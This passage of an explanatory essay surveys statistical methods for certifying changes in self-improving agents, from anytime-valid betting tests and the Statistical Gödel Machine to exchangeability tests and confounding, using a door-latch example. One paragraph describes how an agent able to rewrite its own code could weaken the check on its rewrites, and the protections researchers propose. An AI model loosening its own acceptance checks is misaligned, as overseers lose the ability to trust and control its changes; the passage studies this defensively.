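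An agent might check after every pair and stop as soon as the average is high enough, which for α = 0.05 means a total score above about 2.45√*n*. If the two routines are equally good and sometimes differ, the total score is a random walk with no trend. The law of the iterated logarithm implies that such a walk eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of √*n*, so the agent is certain to accept a useless routine if it keeps going long enough. Statisticians call this the problem of optional stopping.

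Error also adds up when an agent repeats its test of the latch. A latch that fails 0.5% of the time has a 0.7% chance of opening on every one of 1,000 trials chosen in advance. But an agent that restarts its count after every failure will see 1,000 successes in a row after about 30,000 trials on average, and will then falsely claim that the failure rate is at most 0.30%.

The remedy goes back to an inequality that the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. If a quantity is never negative and on average never rises, the probability that it will ever reach *c* times its starting value is at most 1/*c*. The bound of Bengio and colleagues on the posterior of the true theory, with its comparison to a share price, rests on the same argument. To use it for a test, the agent can pretend to bet:

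1. It starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and stakes a fixed fraction of it, say 20%, on the new routine in every pair of trials. Its wealth grows by a factor of 1.2 when the new routine wins, shrinks by a factor of 0.8 when it loses, and stays the same when they tie.
2. If the new routine is no better than the old one, the agent's wealth does not grow on average.
3. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth will ever reach 1/α is then at most α.
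4. The agent accepts the new routine if its wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05.

Because "ever" covers every point in time, the agent can check its wealth any number of times and stop at any point. Such a test is called anytime-valid. With stakes of 20%, the agent needs at least 17 wins to reach a wealth of 20. At the tenth test under the schedule above, it needs a wealth of 2,200, which takes at least 43 wins.

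The zero-failure test for the latch is also a bet of this kind. On each trial, the agent bets all its wealth on "open" at odds that would be fair for a latch with a failure rate of 0.5%. Each opening multiplies its wealth by 1/0.995, and a failure reduces it to zero. After 598 openings in a row, its wealth passes 20, so it can claim a failure rate below 0.5% with 95% confidence. It can check after every trial because a failure ends the test for good. If the agent starts again after a failure, it makes a new bet with new money, which requires a new share of the error budget.

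An agent that wants an estimate instead of a yes-or-no decision can use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with a stated probability, all contain the true value. Sengupta's system uses confidence sequences to monitor its own rewards. The intervals are somewhat wider than fixed-sample intervals because their width includes a logarithmic term that grows with the number of observations.

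### The Statistical Gödel Machine

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, October 2025, substantially revised September 2026) replaces the proof requirement in Schmidhuber's design with such tests and an error budget. The machine adopts a change to itself only if the changed version has a statistical certificate, which means it has passed a test of whether it scores better than the current version on a fixed objective.

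The machine first selects a candidate, for which it may use any old data, and freezes both the candidate and the current version. It then reserves a share α of the error budget before seeing any new observations. Next, it collects paired scores on fresh data and installs the candidate only if the test succeeds. It records the attempt and its share of the budget whether or not the test succeeds, so neither a failed test nor a program restart restores that share.

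Wu and colleagues prove that the probability of ever accepting a candidate that is not an improvement is at most δ. The proof is short:

1. Before each attempt, the machine's history determines the candidate and the share α.
2. If that candidate is no improvement, the test accepts it with a probability of at most α, whatever the history.
3. The probability of a false acceptance at that attempt is therefore at most the average value of α.
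4. The shares never add up to more than δ, so by the union bound the same holds for the probability of at least one false acceptance over the machine's lifetime.

The attempts do not have to be independent. The machine may choose its next candidate based on everything that has happened, as long as the new observations are a valid sample given that choice. If the objective stays the same and the machine changes only when a candidate is accepted, then with probability at least 1 − δ its performance never falls.

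This guarantee is weaker than Schmidhuber's. The certificate covers only the average score on the chosen objective, so it does not account for the option of continuing to search or rule out a rare disaster. The machine may also never accept a candidate, since rejecting every one satisfies the theorem.

#### What the budget bought in simulation

Wu and colleagues tested the method on a small numerical problem with known answers. The machine had to calculate 36 integrals with Simpson's rule, which divides the range of integration into intervals, and it could choose from seven options for the number of intervals. Its utility was the share of integrals that it calculated within a given tolerance. They ran 2,000 trajectories, each with 40 rounds of proposals. A quick screen on eight pairs of scores preceded each full test.

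| Rule for accepting a change | Trajectories with a false acceptance | Final utility | Pairs of scores per trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Screen, then a test at 5% each time | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Screen, then a test within the error budget | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

These figures are for a tolerance of 0.001. The budget eliminated all observed false acceptances but required about 8.9 times as much evidence as the screen alone. Every trajectory in which the screen made an error included a change that made the machine worse. The budget produced no false acceptances in 2,000 trajectories, which puts the upper confidence limit on their true rate at about 0.19%.

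A plain test at 5% for each candidate did just as well with slightly less evidence, so the comparison does not show that the machine needed a budget. At a stricter tolerance of 0.0001, even the screen alone made no errors and reached the same final utility as the full method with less than a third of the evidence. The gain on this problem came from testing on fresh data, which helped only where the screen was unreliable.

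A second simulation, which used artificial candidates of known quality, did show a difference. With the budget, 0.15% to 0.20% of trajectories contained a false acceptance, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% when the machine tested each candidate at the 5% level. But nearly all the false acceptances that the budget prevented were of candidates that neither helped nor hurt. The budget also made the machine miss more real improvements. In one setting where even the larger improvements were small, it accepted an average of 0.32 useful changes per trajectory with the budget and 1.30 with the 5% tests.

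#### Why later tests miss more

The power of a test is the probability that it accepts a candidate that really is better. As the shares of the budget get smaller, power falls unless the machine collects more data. Wu and colleagues calculated this for a candidate that wins 55% of its paired trials and loses 45%, with at most 512 pairs per test:

| Test | Error probability allowed | Power of the test they used | Highest power any test could have |
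|---|---|---|---|
| Single test without a budget | 5% | 28.7% | 73.3% |
| First under the budget | 2.5% | 23.6% | 62.0% |
| Second | 0.83% | 15.1% | 44.8% |
| Tenth | 0.045% | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| Fortieth | 0.003% | 1.0% | 4.0% |

Part of the loss occurs because this particular test always stakes 20% of its wealth. That is too much for such a small advantage, so its wealth tends to shrink slightly even though the candidate is better. But no choice of stakes could give the fortieth test more than a 4% chance of recognising that this candidate is better with 512 pairs (last column).

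More data would solve the problem. A formula in the paper shows that a fixed-sample Hoeffding test has at least 80% power for this candidate with about 1,800 pairs at an error probability of 5%, and with about 4,000 pairs at the fortieth share. A machine that can keep increasing the number of trials in its tests can therefore keep improving. But Wu and colleagues prove that if every test has the same maximum number of win-or-lose trials, the machine will accept only finitely many changes, even if it runs forever and good candidates keep coming. The proof gives no useful estimate of when the machine will stop accepting changes, because the bound on the number of acceptances for 512 trials contains the factor 2⁵¹².

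#### A trial on an image classifier

Wu and colleagues also let the machine change a real learning system, a neural network that sorts photographs into the 100 categories of the ImageNet-100 dataset. After initial training, they trained three copies of the current network further at different learning rates, picked the most accurate copy, and compared it with the current network on 25,000 random draws from a pool of 49,968 images.

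In the first round, the candidate alone was right on 3,941 draws and the parent alone on 954, so the machine adopted the candidate. In the second round, it trained three more branches from the adopted network. The best of them scored 0.43 percentage points higher than its parent on development data. In the test, however, that branch alone was right on 401 draws and its parent alone on 405, so the machine kept the parent. On a separate set of 12,804 images, the first change raised accuracy from 65.4% to 77.4%, while the rejected candidate was 0.04 percentage points more accurate than its parent.

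This one run of two tests shows that the procedure works from end to end, but not how often such a machine makes a wrong decision. A plain test at the 5% level would have led to the same two decisions. The certificate also applies only to the pool of images the machine drew from, so the gain on new photographs needs separate evidence.

The revision reports that some earlier experiments were labeled "accepted" without a valid certificate. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, for instance, 25 paired training runs showed an average gain of 2.35 percentage points, but one of the lower confidence bounds was about −80 points, so it did not rule out a loss.

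### Agents that keep changing themselves

Three related papers cover what else a self-changing agent can guarantee. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study agents that rewrite their harness, which is the prompts, code and tools around a fixed language model. Such an agent usually learns from tasks it failed, so a change may fix those tasks but break others that used to work. Cai and colleagues therefore require the measured gain on failed tasks to exceed the largest possible loss on the rest, after allowing for measurement error.

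The difference between the two is a guaranteed minimum gain. Cai and colleagues prove that if the error probabilities of all steps sum to at most 5%, then with 95% confidence the total improvement is at least the sum of the guaranteed gains. The steps may depend on each other, as in the theorem of Wu and colleagues.

They also prove that improvement takes more data as an agent approaches a perfect score. In the worst case, each halving of the gap to a perfect score at least doubles the number of trial runs any reliable procedure needs. For the rule they analyse near this limit, each required sample size roughly quadruples. More data is needed because the remaining improvements can be no larger than the gap, and smaller differences are harder to detect.

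Their experiment shows how much a cautious rule can miss. Agents proposed 288 harness changes for a set of programming tasks, and the validation rule accepted two. A later audit on other tasks estimated that between 26% and 39% of the changes, depending on how the agents generated them, met the target for improvement. Those estimates are noisy, and the target was loose enough that meeting it did not guarantee an overall gain. But for one rejected change, more runs supported an overall gain of at least 5.6 percentage points on the audit tasks. The rule had rejected it because the lower bound on its gain from failed tasks was 0.038, below the required 0.05.

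The main results assume that the tasks and the scoring stay the same. They also give little indication of whether an agent will keep finding improvements. Cai and colleagues construct a case in which a successful first change leaves the agent unable to generate any further change that meets the target.

#### When the agent produces its own evidence

Sengupta looks at agents that influence the tasks they receive, write their own tests or train on their own output. Most guarantees assume that the data source does not depend on the learner. If an agent violates that assumption, the guarantee no longer applies, though its conclusion may still be true. Sengupta's system combines several published methods, including a test with an error budget based on the Statistical Gödel Machine. He proves no new bounds and leaves open whether the budget still limits false acceptances when the agent proposes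 its own changes and those changes affect its later data.

The experiments do not settle the question either. The system solved 34 of 52 software problems with its full set of methods and 29 with all of them switched off, but the full set left out the budgeted test because it took too long to run. When Sengupta ran that test alone, it accepted no changes, so the configuration was effectively the same as the one that solved 29 problems, yet the agent solved 36. Chance alone can therefore produce a difference of seven problems, more than the five gained with the full set.

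His acceptance rule also allows a small loss, unlike that of Wu and colleagues, who warn that such losses can accumulate. Fifty accepted changes that each cost a tenth of a percentage point would lower performance by five points, even if every test was correct by its own standard.

#### How much an agent may learn to express

*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) examines agents that change the range of rules they can learn. It measures this range by its VC dimension, the size of the largest set of cases that the rules can fit whatever the yes-or-no answers are. Suppose the agent predicts from the temperature whether the latch will stick. The VC dimension is 1 if the agent can only learn rules of the form "it sticks below a certain temperature", and *d* + 1 if it can use the sign of a polynomial of degree *d*. With degree 999, it can fit any record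 of 1,000 trials, each at a different temperature, even if the latch sticks at random, so a perfect fit is no evidence that its rule will predict trial 1,001.

An agent might raise the degree step by step because each step improves the fit. Wang and colleagues prove that a guarantee for every possible data distribution still holds after such changes if and only if all the rules the agent could ever reach, taken together, have a finite VC dimension. A finite VC dimension at each step is not enough. This result concerns worst cases, and they acknowledge that large neural networks often predict well where such theory offers no guarantee.

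They also propose a criterion for accepting changes. The agent fixes a large but limited range of rules in advance and stays within it. It accepts a change only if the error on separate validation data falls by at least the statistical margin plus a set amount. The margin holds for all rules in the range at once, so the agent can use the same validation data for any number of changes without using up an error budget. This requires a wider margin, which grows with the VC dimension of the whole range. The required improvement also limits the number of changes. An agent whose predictions are wrong 20% of the time can accept at most 20 changes if each must lower the true error by one percentage point.

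The guarantee fails if the agent adjusts the range or the thresholds after looking at the validation data. It also requires i.i.d. observations and a reliable way to calculate an upper bound on the VC dimension. Wang and colleagues describe finding such a method as an open practical problem for agents that change several of their parts at once.

They also do not solve the problem of protecting the acceptance rule itself. An agent that can rewrite any part of its code can also rewrite the part that checks its rewrites, and it may gain in the short term by making the check less strict. Wang and colleagues suggest making the rule unchangeable, enforcing it from outside, or requiring every change to the rule to preserve the same limit. Wu and colleagues place the evaluator, the test data and the record of the budget in a protected layer that no candidate may alter. Their machine therefore lacks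 the distinctive feature of Schmidhuber's design, the ability to rewrite all of its own code.

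## The assumption that observations are independent and identically distributed

After 1,000 openings, the agent claimed with 95% confidence that its latch fails at most 0.30% of the time. That claim depends on the axiom that the trials are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Independence means no trial affects another, and identical distribution means the chance of failure is the same every time.

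### What each half of the axiom does

Independence allowed the agent to multiply the 1,000 separate chances of an opening. Identical distribution made each of those chances equal to 1 − *p*, and it also allows the agent to use the same *p* for trial 1,001.

If the agent still assumes that the trials are independent, but lets each have its own failure chance, the 0.30% bound still applies to the average failure chance over the recorded trials. This is because, for a given average, the probability of 1,000 openings is highest when all the trials have the same failure chance. Hoeffding's inequality also holds for the average, because its proof bounds each trial's contribution without assuming that the trials have the same mean. But this average covers only trials 1 to 1,000, and trial 1,001 could have any failure chance.

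The bound weakens more when the trials are not independent. Suppose the motor controller recalibrates itself before trials 1, 51, 101 and so on, and a bad calibration keeps the latch shut until the next recalibration. The trials then succeed or fail in batches of 50, so the 1,000 trials amount to only 20 independent ones. The 95% bound becomes 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 13.9%, instead of 0.30%.

An agent that doesn't know about the batches will keep claiming an upper bound of 0.30%. If 5% of calibrations are bad, it calculates the chance of a perfect record as 0.95¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 in 10²³, but the true chance is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. For a latch that fails just over 0.30% of the time, the procedure makes a false claim in 94% of cases, although its nominal error probability is 5%. To get the bound below the 0.5% threshold for deleting the door check, the agent would need 598 perfect batches, or 29,900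 trials.

An agent with a perfect record can't tell whether its 1,000 openings came from 1,000 independent events or from 20 independent batches of 50. It could detect the batches only if there were failures, which would come 50 at a time.

### Why an agent's own data are seldom i.i.d.

Campi's urn is in the same state before every draw, but nobody resets a latch between trials. Each command leaves the motor warmer and the battery a little emptier, and a bolt that has jammed is usually still jammed a second later. Trials close together in time therefore tend to resemble each other more than trials far apart.

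The agent's actions also determine what it observes. The theory of prediction for agents in *Universal AI as Imitation* accounts for this by assigning probabilities to whole histories of alternating actions and observations, instead of to strings that a passive observer receives. Suppose the latch fails 10% of the time when the bolt is wet and never when it is dry, and the agent has only used the door in dry weather. Its 1,000 trials may be i.i.d., but a trial on a wet day would come from a different distribution.

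Learning adds a further problem because the agent changes its behaviour in response to its results. Suppose a latch fails half the time, independently at each trial. The agent tries it once, gives up if the latch fails, and otherwise tries once more. The share of failures in its record is then 100% in half of all cases, 50% in a quarter and 0% in a quarter. The average is 62.5%, although the latch fails 50% of the time. The exploding bandit of Bengio and colleagues broke the i.i.d. axiom in the same way.

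### Can the agent prove the axiom?

A record of yes-or-no results can't prove or disprove that the trials were i.i.d. A latch that fails half the time, independently on each trial, can produce any record, so no record contradicts the i.i.d. assumption. But a latch built to follow a fixed list of those same results would produce the record with certainty, so the record doesn't imply the assumption either.

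No useful statistical test can reject the i.i.d. axiom on the agent's actual record of 1,000 openings without a failure. A test rejects a hypothesis when the record falls in a set chosen in advance, and its false-alarm probability is the highest probability of rejection when the hypothesis is true. *Stationarity as a Path Property with Applications in Time Series Analysis* (2015) explains the problem for the related hypothesis of stationarity, that the probabilities do not shift with time. A process that always produces the same constant record is stationary, so a test that rejects this record is always wrong about that process. A latch that never fails is such a process, and it is also i.i.d., with *p* = 0. A test that rejected the axiom on the agent's record would therefore have a false-alarm probability of 100%.

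For other records, the answer depends on what the agent tests the axiom against. In *A complete characterization of testable hypotheses*, Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf (2026) give the exact condition for a test to beat guessing, meaning that its lowest probability of rejection under the alternative exceeds its false-alarm probability. The condition uses mixtures. A mixture is the distribution of the data when someone picks one of a hypothesis's distributions at random and draws the data from it. If a mixture from one hypothesis gives every event the same probability as a mixture from the other, no test can beat guessing. Otherwise, the possible advantage depends on how far apart the two sets of mixtures are, after a technical completion of each set.

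Suppose the alternative to i.i.d. trials is that the latch follows a fixed table of 1,000 results that are not all the same. Someone could fill in the table by tossing a fair coin 1,000 times, starting over if every toss came out the same. This latch would behave almost exactly like an i.i.d. latch with a 50% failure rate. The probability of any event differs by at most 2⁻⁹⁹⁹ between the two latches, so no test for telling them apart can beat guessing by more than that.

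A narrower alternative can make the task easy. Larsson and colleagues discuss an example in which each reading is a number between 0 and 1, either fixed at an unknown value or drawn uniformly at random each time. A single reading cannot distinguish the two cases, but two readings from the same source can do so perfectly, because they agree if the value is fixed and almost surely differ if it is random.

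Some recent work studies tests that are certain to detect a false hypothesis eventually, but it assumes i.i.d. observations, so it doesn't help an agent that doubts the i.i.d. axiom itself. Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Power-one sequential tests for $\mathcal{P}$ against $\mathcal{P}^c$*, prove that such tests exist for a large class of hypotheses about the common distribution. For the latch, one such hypothesis is "the failure rate is at most 0.5%". The agent can test it with a false-alarm probability of at most 5% over an unlimited number of trials, and if the true rate is higher, the test will eventually reject it with probability 1. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) shows that a test of this kind exists exactly when there is a countable list of fixed-sample tests such that, for every alternative, at least one of them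 rejects under that alternative with a probability higher than its false-alarm probability.

### Betting against exchangeability

In practice, statisticians usually test a weaker property, exchangeability, which means that the joint probability of the trials does not depend on their order. Every i.i.d. sequence is exchangeable, so evidence against exchangeability is also evidence against the i.i.d. axiom.

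*Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2019) reviews conformal test martingales, which Vovk and his co-authors developed. These tests use the same imaginary betting as the anytime-valid tests for candidate rewrites. Suppose the agent also records how long each opening takes.

1. After every trial, the agent gives each trial so far a score for how unusual it is, such as the distance of its opening time from the median. The scores must not depend on the order of the trials.
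2. It calculates a p-value for the newest trial, which is the share of trials so far with a higher score. A random number breaks ties. If trial 1,000 is the most unusual so far, its p-value is below 0.001.
3. If the trials are exchangeable, the newest one is equally likely to have any rank. The p-values are then independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.
4. The agent starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the p-values are not spread evenly. Before each trial, it chooses a payoff for every possible p-value, with an average payoff of 1, and afterwards it multiplies its wealth by the payoff for the p-value that occurred.

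Suppose each trial multiplies the agent's wealth by 1.5 − *p*, where *p* now stands for the trial's p-value, so that the agent profits from unusual trials. If the motor begins to wear and 14 trials in a row have a p-value of 0.1, the agent's wealth grows by a factor of 1.4 each time, from 1 to 111. If the trials are exchangeable, the probability that the agent's wealth will ever reach 100 is at most 1%, by Ville's inequality.

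The agent has then proved that an event with a probability of at most 1% has happened if the trials are exchangeable, but not that they aren't exchangeable. In *Betting on Moments*, Hallberg Szabadváry (2026) justifies rejecting exchangeability with Cournot's principle, which holds that one can be practically certain that an event of very small probability will not occur. A proof-based agent would have to adopt this principle as an additional rule, and the rule will sometimes mislead it.

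Vovk applied the tests to a collection of handwritten digits from the US Postal Service. A digit's score was its distance from the nearest image with the same label, divided by its distance from the nearest image with a different label. A conventional test on these scores gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ with the ordinary measure of distance and 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ with a more sophisticated one. The betting test also ended with enormous wealth. Vovk also found very strong evidence against the i.i.d. hypothesis in a Brazilian courier company's record of staff absences over three years.

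The outcome depends on which bets the agent makes. The Simple Jumper, a simple and fast method, bets that the p-values are too high or too low on average, and moves its wealth among five such bets. Suppose the p-values alternate between 0.05 and 0.95. Their average is 0.5, as expected under the assumption, so a bet on high p-values multiplies the agent's wealth by 0.55 and then by 1.45, a loss of about 20% per pair. Hallberg Szabadváry extends the method with curved payoffs. One of them, 1 + ½(6*p*² − 6*p* + 1), multiplies the agent's wealth by 1.36 at both values, so the wealth passes 100 after 16 trials. Betting on several curves at once detects more kinds of deviation but soon requires too much computation, so Hallberg Szabadváry proposes an approximation that requires less.

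If the agent records only whether the latch opened, 1,000 openings all have the same score. Random tie-breaking alone then determines the p-values, and the agent's wealth does not tend to grow.

### Which bets have any power

Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2021), in *Testing exchangeability*, prove that an agent can never gain anything by betting directly on whether the latch will open on the next trial, without using p-values. Suppose a bet multiplies the agent's wealth by *a* if the latch fails and by *b* if it opens. To limit false alarms, the bet must not be profitable on average against any i.i.d. latch. This means that *a* can be at most 1, because the latch might almost always fail, and *b* can be at most 1, because it might almost always open. The agent's wealth therefore never rises, however irregular the latch is.

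Conformal tests avoid this problem in part because their bets are placed on p-values, which contain less information than the full record. The random numbers that break ties also matter, especially for yes-or-no results. Ramdas and colleagues found a solution that needs neither p-values nor random numbers. They imagine one gambler for each possible failure rate, betting only against that rate, and take the lowest wealth of any gambler as the evidence. If the latch is i.i.d., one of the gamblers is betting against its true failure rate. That gambler has at most a 5% chance of reaching a wealth of 20, so the lowest wealth also has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20.

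This lowest wealth is the probability of the record under some alternative, divided by the highest probability that any i.i.d. latch gives it. Suppose the alternative is that the latch strictly alternates between open and shut, beginning with open. If the latch does this for five trials, the alternative gives the record a probability of 1, while no i.i.d. latch gives it more than 3.5%. The ratio is about 29, which is enough to reject exchangeability at the 5% level.

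For general use, Ramdas and colleagues average over all alternatives in which the chance of failure depends only on the previous result. Their formula works well on the latch with batches of 50. Suppose the first six calibrations are good and the seventh is bad, so the latch opens 300 times and then sticks. The evidence falls to 0.016 over those 300 openings, then rises to 2.3 at the second failure and 208 at the third. An agent with a 5% limit on false alarms would reject exchangeability three trials into the bad batch. If the latch opens in all 1,000 trials, the evidence ends at 0.009.

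Ramdas and colleagues prove that this test will eventually detect any latch whose chance of failure depends on the previous result, provided the latch cannot get stuck in one state forever. No test can detect every departure from exchangeability. If a latch has a 10% chance of failing at its first trial and a 20% chance at every later one, its trials are not exchangeable, but only the first trial could provide evidence of this. This test can also miss a lasting pattern. If a latch keeps opening twice and then failing twice, each result is followed equally often by the same result and by the opposite one, so the evidence against exchangeability shrinks towards zero. A version of the test that uses the last two results would detect this pattern.

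A later method has the agent bet on two trials at a time. *Testing exchangeability by pairwise betting* (2023) shows that such bets can have power even though bets on single trials have none. For any i.i.d. latch, "open, shut" is as likely as "shut, open", so a bet on the order is fair whatever the failure rate. If failures tend to persist, "open, shut" is the more likely order after an opening, and the agent can profit. But bets on pairs would never detect the batches of 50, because both trials of a pair always fall in the same batch and have the same result, and no valid bet on pairs can make a profit when the two results are equal.

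### What exchangeability is enough for

An agent that doubts the i.i.d. axiom can instead assume exchangeability, a weaker axiom that is still enough for the latch bound. In 1937 Bruno de Finetti published a theorem that every infinite exchangeable sequence is a mixture of i.i.d. sequences. The latch therefore behaves as if its failure rate had been drawn at random once, before the first trial, and all the trials were independent given that rate. The agent can still claim with 95% confidence that the rate drawn for this latch is at most 0.30%.

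*Exchangeability and randomness for infinite and finite sequences* (Vovk, 2025) shows that, for infinite sequences, assuming exchangeability permits the same tests and predictions as assuming i.i.d. observations. For these sequences, the probability of any event under an exchangeable source is an average of its probabilities under i.i.d. sources, so it cannot be higher than the highest of them. Any limit on the probability of a false alarm that holds for all i.i.d. sources therefore also holds for all exchangeable ones.

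The theorem does not hold for sequences of a fixed length. Suppose a latch will receive only 1,001 commands, and the manufacturer has built it to fail on exactly one of them, chosen at random. Its trials are exchangeable because the failure is equally likely to fall at any position. But if the latch opens on the first 1,000 commands, it is certain to fail on the last. The probability of 1,000 openings followed by a failure is 1 in 1,001 for this latch, compared with at most about 1 in 2,700 for any latch whose trials are i.i.d.

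The gap between the two axioms can be much larger when there are more than two possible results. Vovk considers the event that *N* observations are the whole numbers from 1 to *N* in some order. A shuffled list of these numbers is certain to produce this event. An i.i.d. source produces it with probability at most 0.6% when *N* is 7 and below one in three million when *N* is 18.

Some predictions are still possible if a finite sequence is exchangeable. If all 1,001 opening times are exchangeable, the last is equally likely to have any rank, so the probability that it is longer than all the others is at most 1 in 1,001. Conformal prediction, the method behind the p-values above, extends this argument to other kinds of data. The same argument implies that, with 1,000 earlier trials, conformal prediction cannot make an informative prediction with an error probability below 1 in 1,001.

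An agent can sometimes create exchangeability, because a randomly shuffled sequence is always exchangeable. If a building has 2,000 latches and the agent tests 1,000 of them chosen at random, the tested and untested latches are exchangeable by design, and the agent needs an axiom only about its random numbers. It cannot do the same for repeated trials of a single latch, because it cannot shuffle tomorrow's trial in among yesterday's.

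### Bounding each trial given the past

The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality requires neither independence nor exchangeability. Let *q*ᵢ be the chance that trial *i* fails, given everything that happened before it. The earlier proof of Hoeffding's inequality used independence to split one large average into a product of 1,000 separate ones. The agent can instead handle the trials one at a time, starting with the last:

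1. Let Xᵢ be 1 if trial *i* fails and 0 if the latch opens. Given the past, the difference *q*ᵢ − Xᵢ has an average of zero and varies over a range of length 1.
2. By Hoeffding's lemma, the average of e^(t(qᵢ − Xᵢ)), given the past, is therefore at most e^(t²/8).
3. The agent replaces the factor for trial 1,000 with this limit, then the factor for trial 999, and so on back to the first trial. It ends up with the same bound as before, e^(−2nε²).

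After 1,000 openings, the agent can claim with 95% confidence that the average of the *q*ᵢ over the recorded trials was at most 3.9%. This holds however the trials depend on each other, even if the agent chose its actions based on earlier results. To extend the bound to trial 1,001, the agent needs an axiom that relates that trial to the earlier ones, for example that *q*ᵢ is the same at every trial.

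The latch with batches of 50 shows why this additional axiom matters. Suppose 10% of calibrations are bad and all 20 so far have been good. At the first trial of each batch, the chance of failure was 10%. Once the latch had opened on that trial, it could not fail on the other 49. The average of the *q*ᵢ over the 1,000 trials was therefore 0.2%, well within the bound. But trial 1,001 begins a new batch, so its chance of failure is 10%.

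Bets on single trials work well for testing hypotheses that restrict each observation given the past, such as "whatever has happened so far, the next trial fails with a probability of at most 0.5%", although they are useless for testing exchangeability. *Sequential testing of conditionally constrained hypotheses* (2026) proves that, for such hypotheses, no anytime-valid measure of evidence can do better than a suitable series of bets on single observations, with stakes that depend only on earlier observations. This is useful for an agent that chooses its own trials. *Multi-Armed Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (2026) studies betting tests for data that come from several sources, or arms.

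### Markov chains and mixing times

In a Markov chain, the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. Suppose the latch is a Markov chain with two states, "open" and "shut". After an opening, the next trial fails with probability *a*, and after a failure, the next trial opens with probability *b*. Over many trials, the fraction that fail approaches *a*/(*a* + *b*). If *a* and *b* are both small, openings and failures come in long runs, so each new trial adds little information.

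The mixing time of a chain measures how many steps it takes until the starting state hardly affects the probabilities of the current one. The closely related relaxation time is easier to calculate. For a latch whose results tend to persist, it equals 1/(*a* + *b*), and it is 1 if the trials are independent. If the agent has an axiom that gives the relaxation time, and the chain has already settled into its long-run behaviour before the first trial, the probability of 1,000 openings leads to these bounds:

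| Relaxation time in trials | 95% upper bound on the long-run failure rate after 1,000 openings |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30% |
| 10 | 3.0% |
| 50 | 14.2% |
| 100 | 26.8% |
| 1,000 | 88% |
| No known limit | 95% |

A relaxation time of 50 has almost the same effect as batches of 50. For records that contain failures, the agent can use a version of Hoeffding's inequality for Markov chains, which replaces the number of trials with a smaller effective number. With a relaxation time of 50, 1,000 trials count as about 10, and the margin grows from 3.9% to about 38.5%.

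The designer may not know the relaxation time, so it would help if the agent could learn it from its record. *Mixing Time Estimation in Reversible Markov Chains from a Single Sample Path* (Hsu, Kontorovich and Szepesvári, 2015) gave the first method for calculating an interval that contains the mixing time with a chosen confidence, using one continuous record and no knowledge of the chain's probabilities. Earlier methods gave only a single estimate, needed additional knowledge, or required a way to reset the chain. The width of the interval shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of observations.

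The method replaces an axiom about the relaxation time with axioms about the type of chain. The chain must have a finite number of states and be able to get from any state to any other. It must also be reversible, which means that a recording of its long-run behaviour looks statistically the same when played backwards. Every two-state latch of this kind is reversible. But the agent also has to observe the states, and a sensor that reports only "open" or "shut" doesn't show the motor's temperature or the trial's position in a batch.

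Hsu and colleagues also prove that, without further restrictions on the chain, no method can determine the mixing time to within a constant factor until the record contains, on average, a number of visits to each state at least proportional to the relaxation time. The agent's record of 1,000 openings contains no visits to "shut", so the agent can't learn from it how long the latch would stay shut after a failure. The agent needs to know this to decide how much evidence its 1,000 trials provide.

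### Ergodicity alone

The last row of the table uses an even weaker axiom, that the process is stationary and ergodic. Ergodicity means, roughly, that a single endless run shows all of the process's long-run behaviour. By the ergodic theorem, the observed share of failures then approaches the true long-run rate with probability 1. But the theorem doesn't give a rate of convergence, so the agent never knows how close the observed share is to the true rate.

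Suppose that after every trial the latch has a one-in-a-billion chance of switching from opening to failing, or back. It fails half the time in the long run, but almost half of all 1,000-trial records contain only openings. Even a latch that fails 94% of the time has a nearly 6% chance of opening 1,000 times in a row if it switches rarely enough. With ergodicity as its only axiom, the agent can therefore claim only that the latch fails at most 95% of the time, the same bound it would get from a single opening.

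Ergodicity makes it possible to test for independence in a weak sense. *Inferring the mixing properties of an ergodic process* (2021) describes a test, first found by Morvai and Weiss, that outputs a guess after each observation about whether a stationary ergodic process is i.i.d. With probability 1, all the guesses are correct from some point on. Like Gold's language learner, the agent cannot tell whether it has reached that point.

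An agent cannot always test whether two processes are independent of each other. Suppose it wants to know whether a latch's failures are independent of the weather. *Asymptotic nonparametric statistical analysis of stationary time series* (2019) proves that, if the agent assumes only that the latch and the weather are jointly stationary and ergodic, no test can both keep false alarms below a chosen limit and eventually detect every kind of dependence. Such a test exists if the agent can also assume that the processes are Markov chains.

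## Why controlled experiments are hard for an agent inside its environment

Suppose an agent finds that a latch's failures do depend on something else in its record. It has tried this second latch 2,000 times and oiled the bolt before half of the trials. The latch failed in 1.9% of the oiled trials and in 9.1% of the others, a gap far too wide to put down to chance. The agent would now like to prove that oil prevents failures, so that it can plan to oil the bolt every time. But it oiled mostly on warm days, and the latch sticks mostly on cold ones:

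| Weather | Failures with oil | Failures without oil |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | 9 in 900 (1%) | 1 in 100 (1%) |
| Cold | 10 in 100 (10%) | 90 in 900 (10%) |
| Total | 19 in 1,000 (1.9%) | 91 in 1,000 (9.1%) |

The oil does nothing in this example. In either kind of weather, the latch fails equally often with and without it. The totals differ only because nine in ten oiled trials took place in warm weather and nine in ten unoiled trials in the cold. Statisticians call the weather a confounder because it influences both the action and the result.

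### What a record of actions leaves open

An agent that recorded the weather can correct for it by comparing oiled and unoiled trials separately for warm and cold days, then averaging the results. Half the trials took place in each kind of weather, so the estimated failure rate is 5.5% both with and without oil. This correction relies on the axiom that nothing else influences both the oiling and the latch. If a caretaker charges the battery whenever the agent fetches the oil can, the axiom is false and the corrected figures may be wrong too.

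Recording more conditions doesn't remove the need for assumptions. Robins, Scheines and colleagues point out in *Uniform consistency in causal inference* (2003) that even someone who had measured everything that came before the action would still need substantive prior information. Twenty yes-or-no conditions have over a million combinations, so an agent with 2,000 trials may rarely find an oiled and an unoiled trial under the same conditions.

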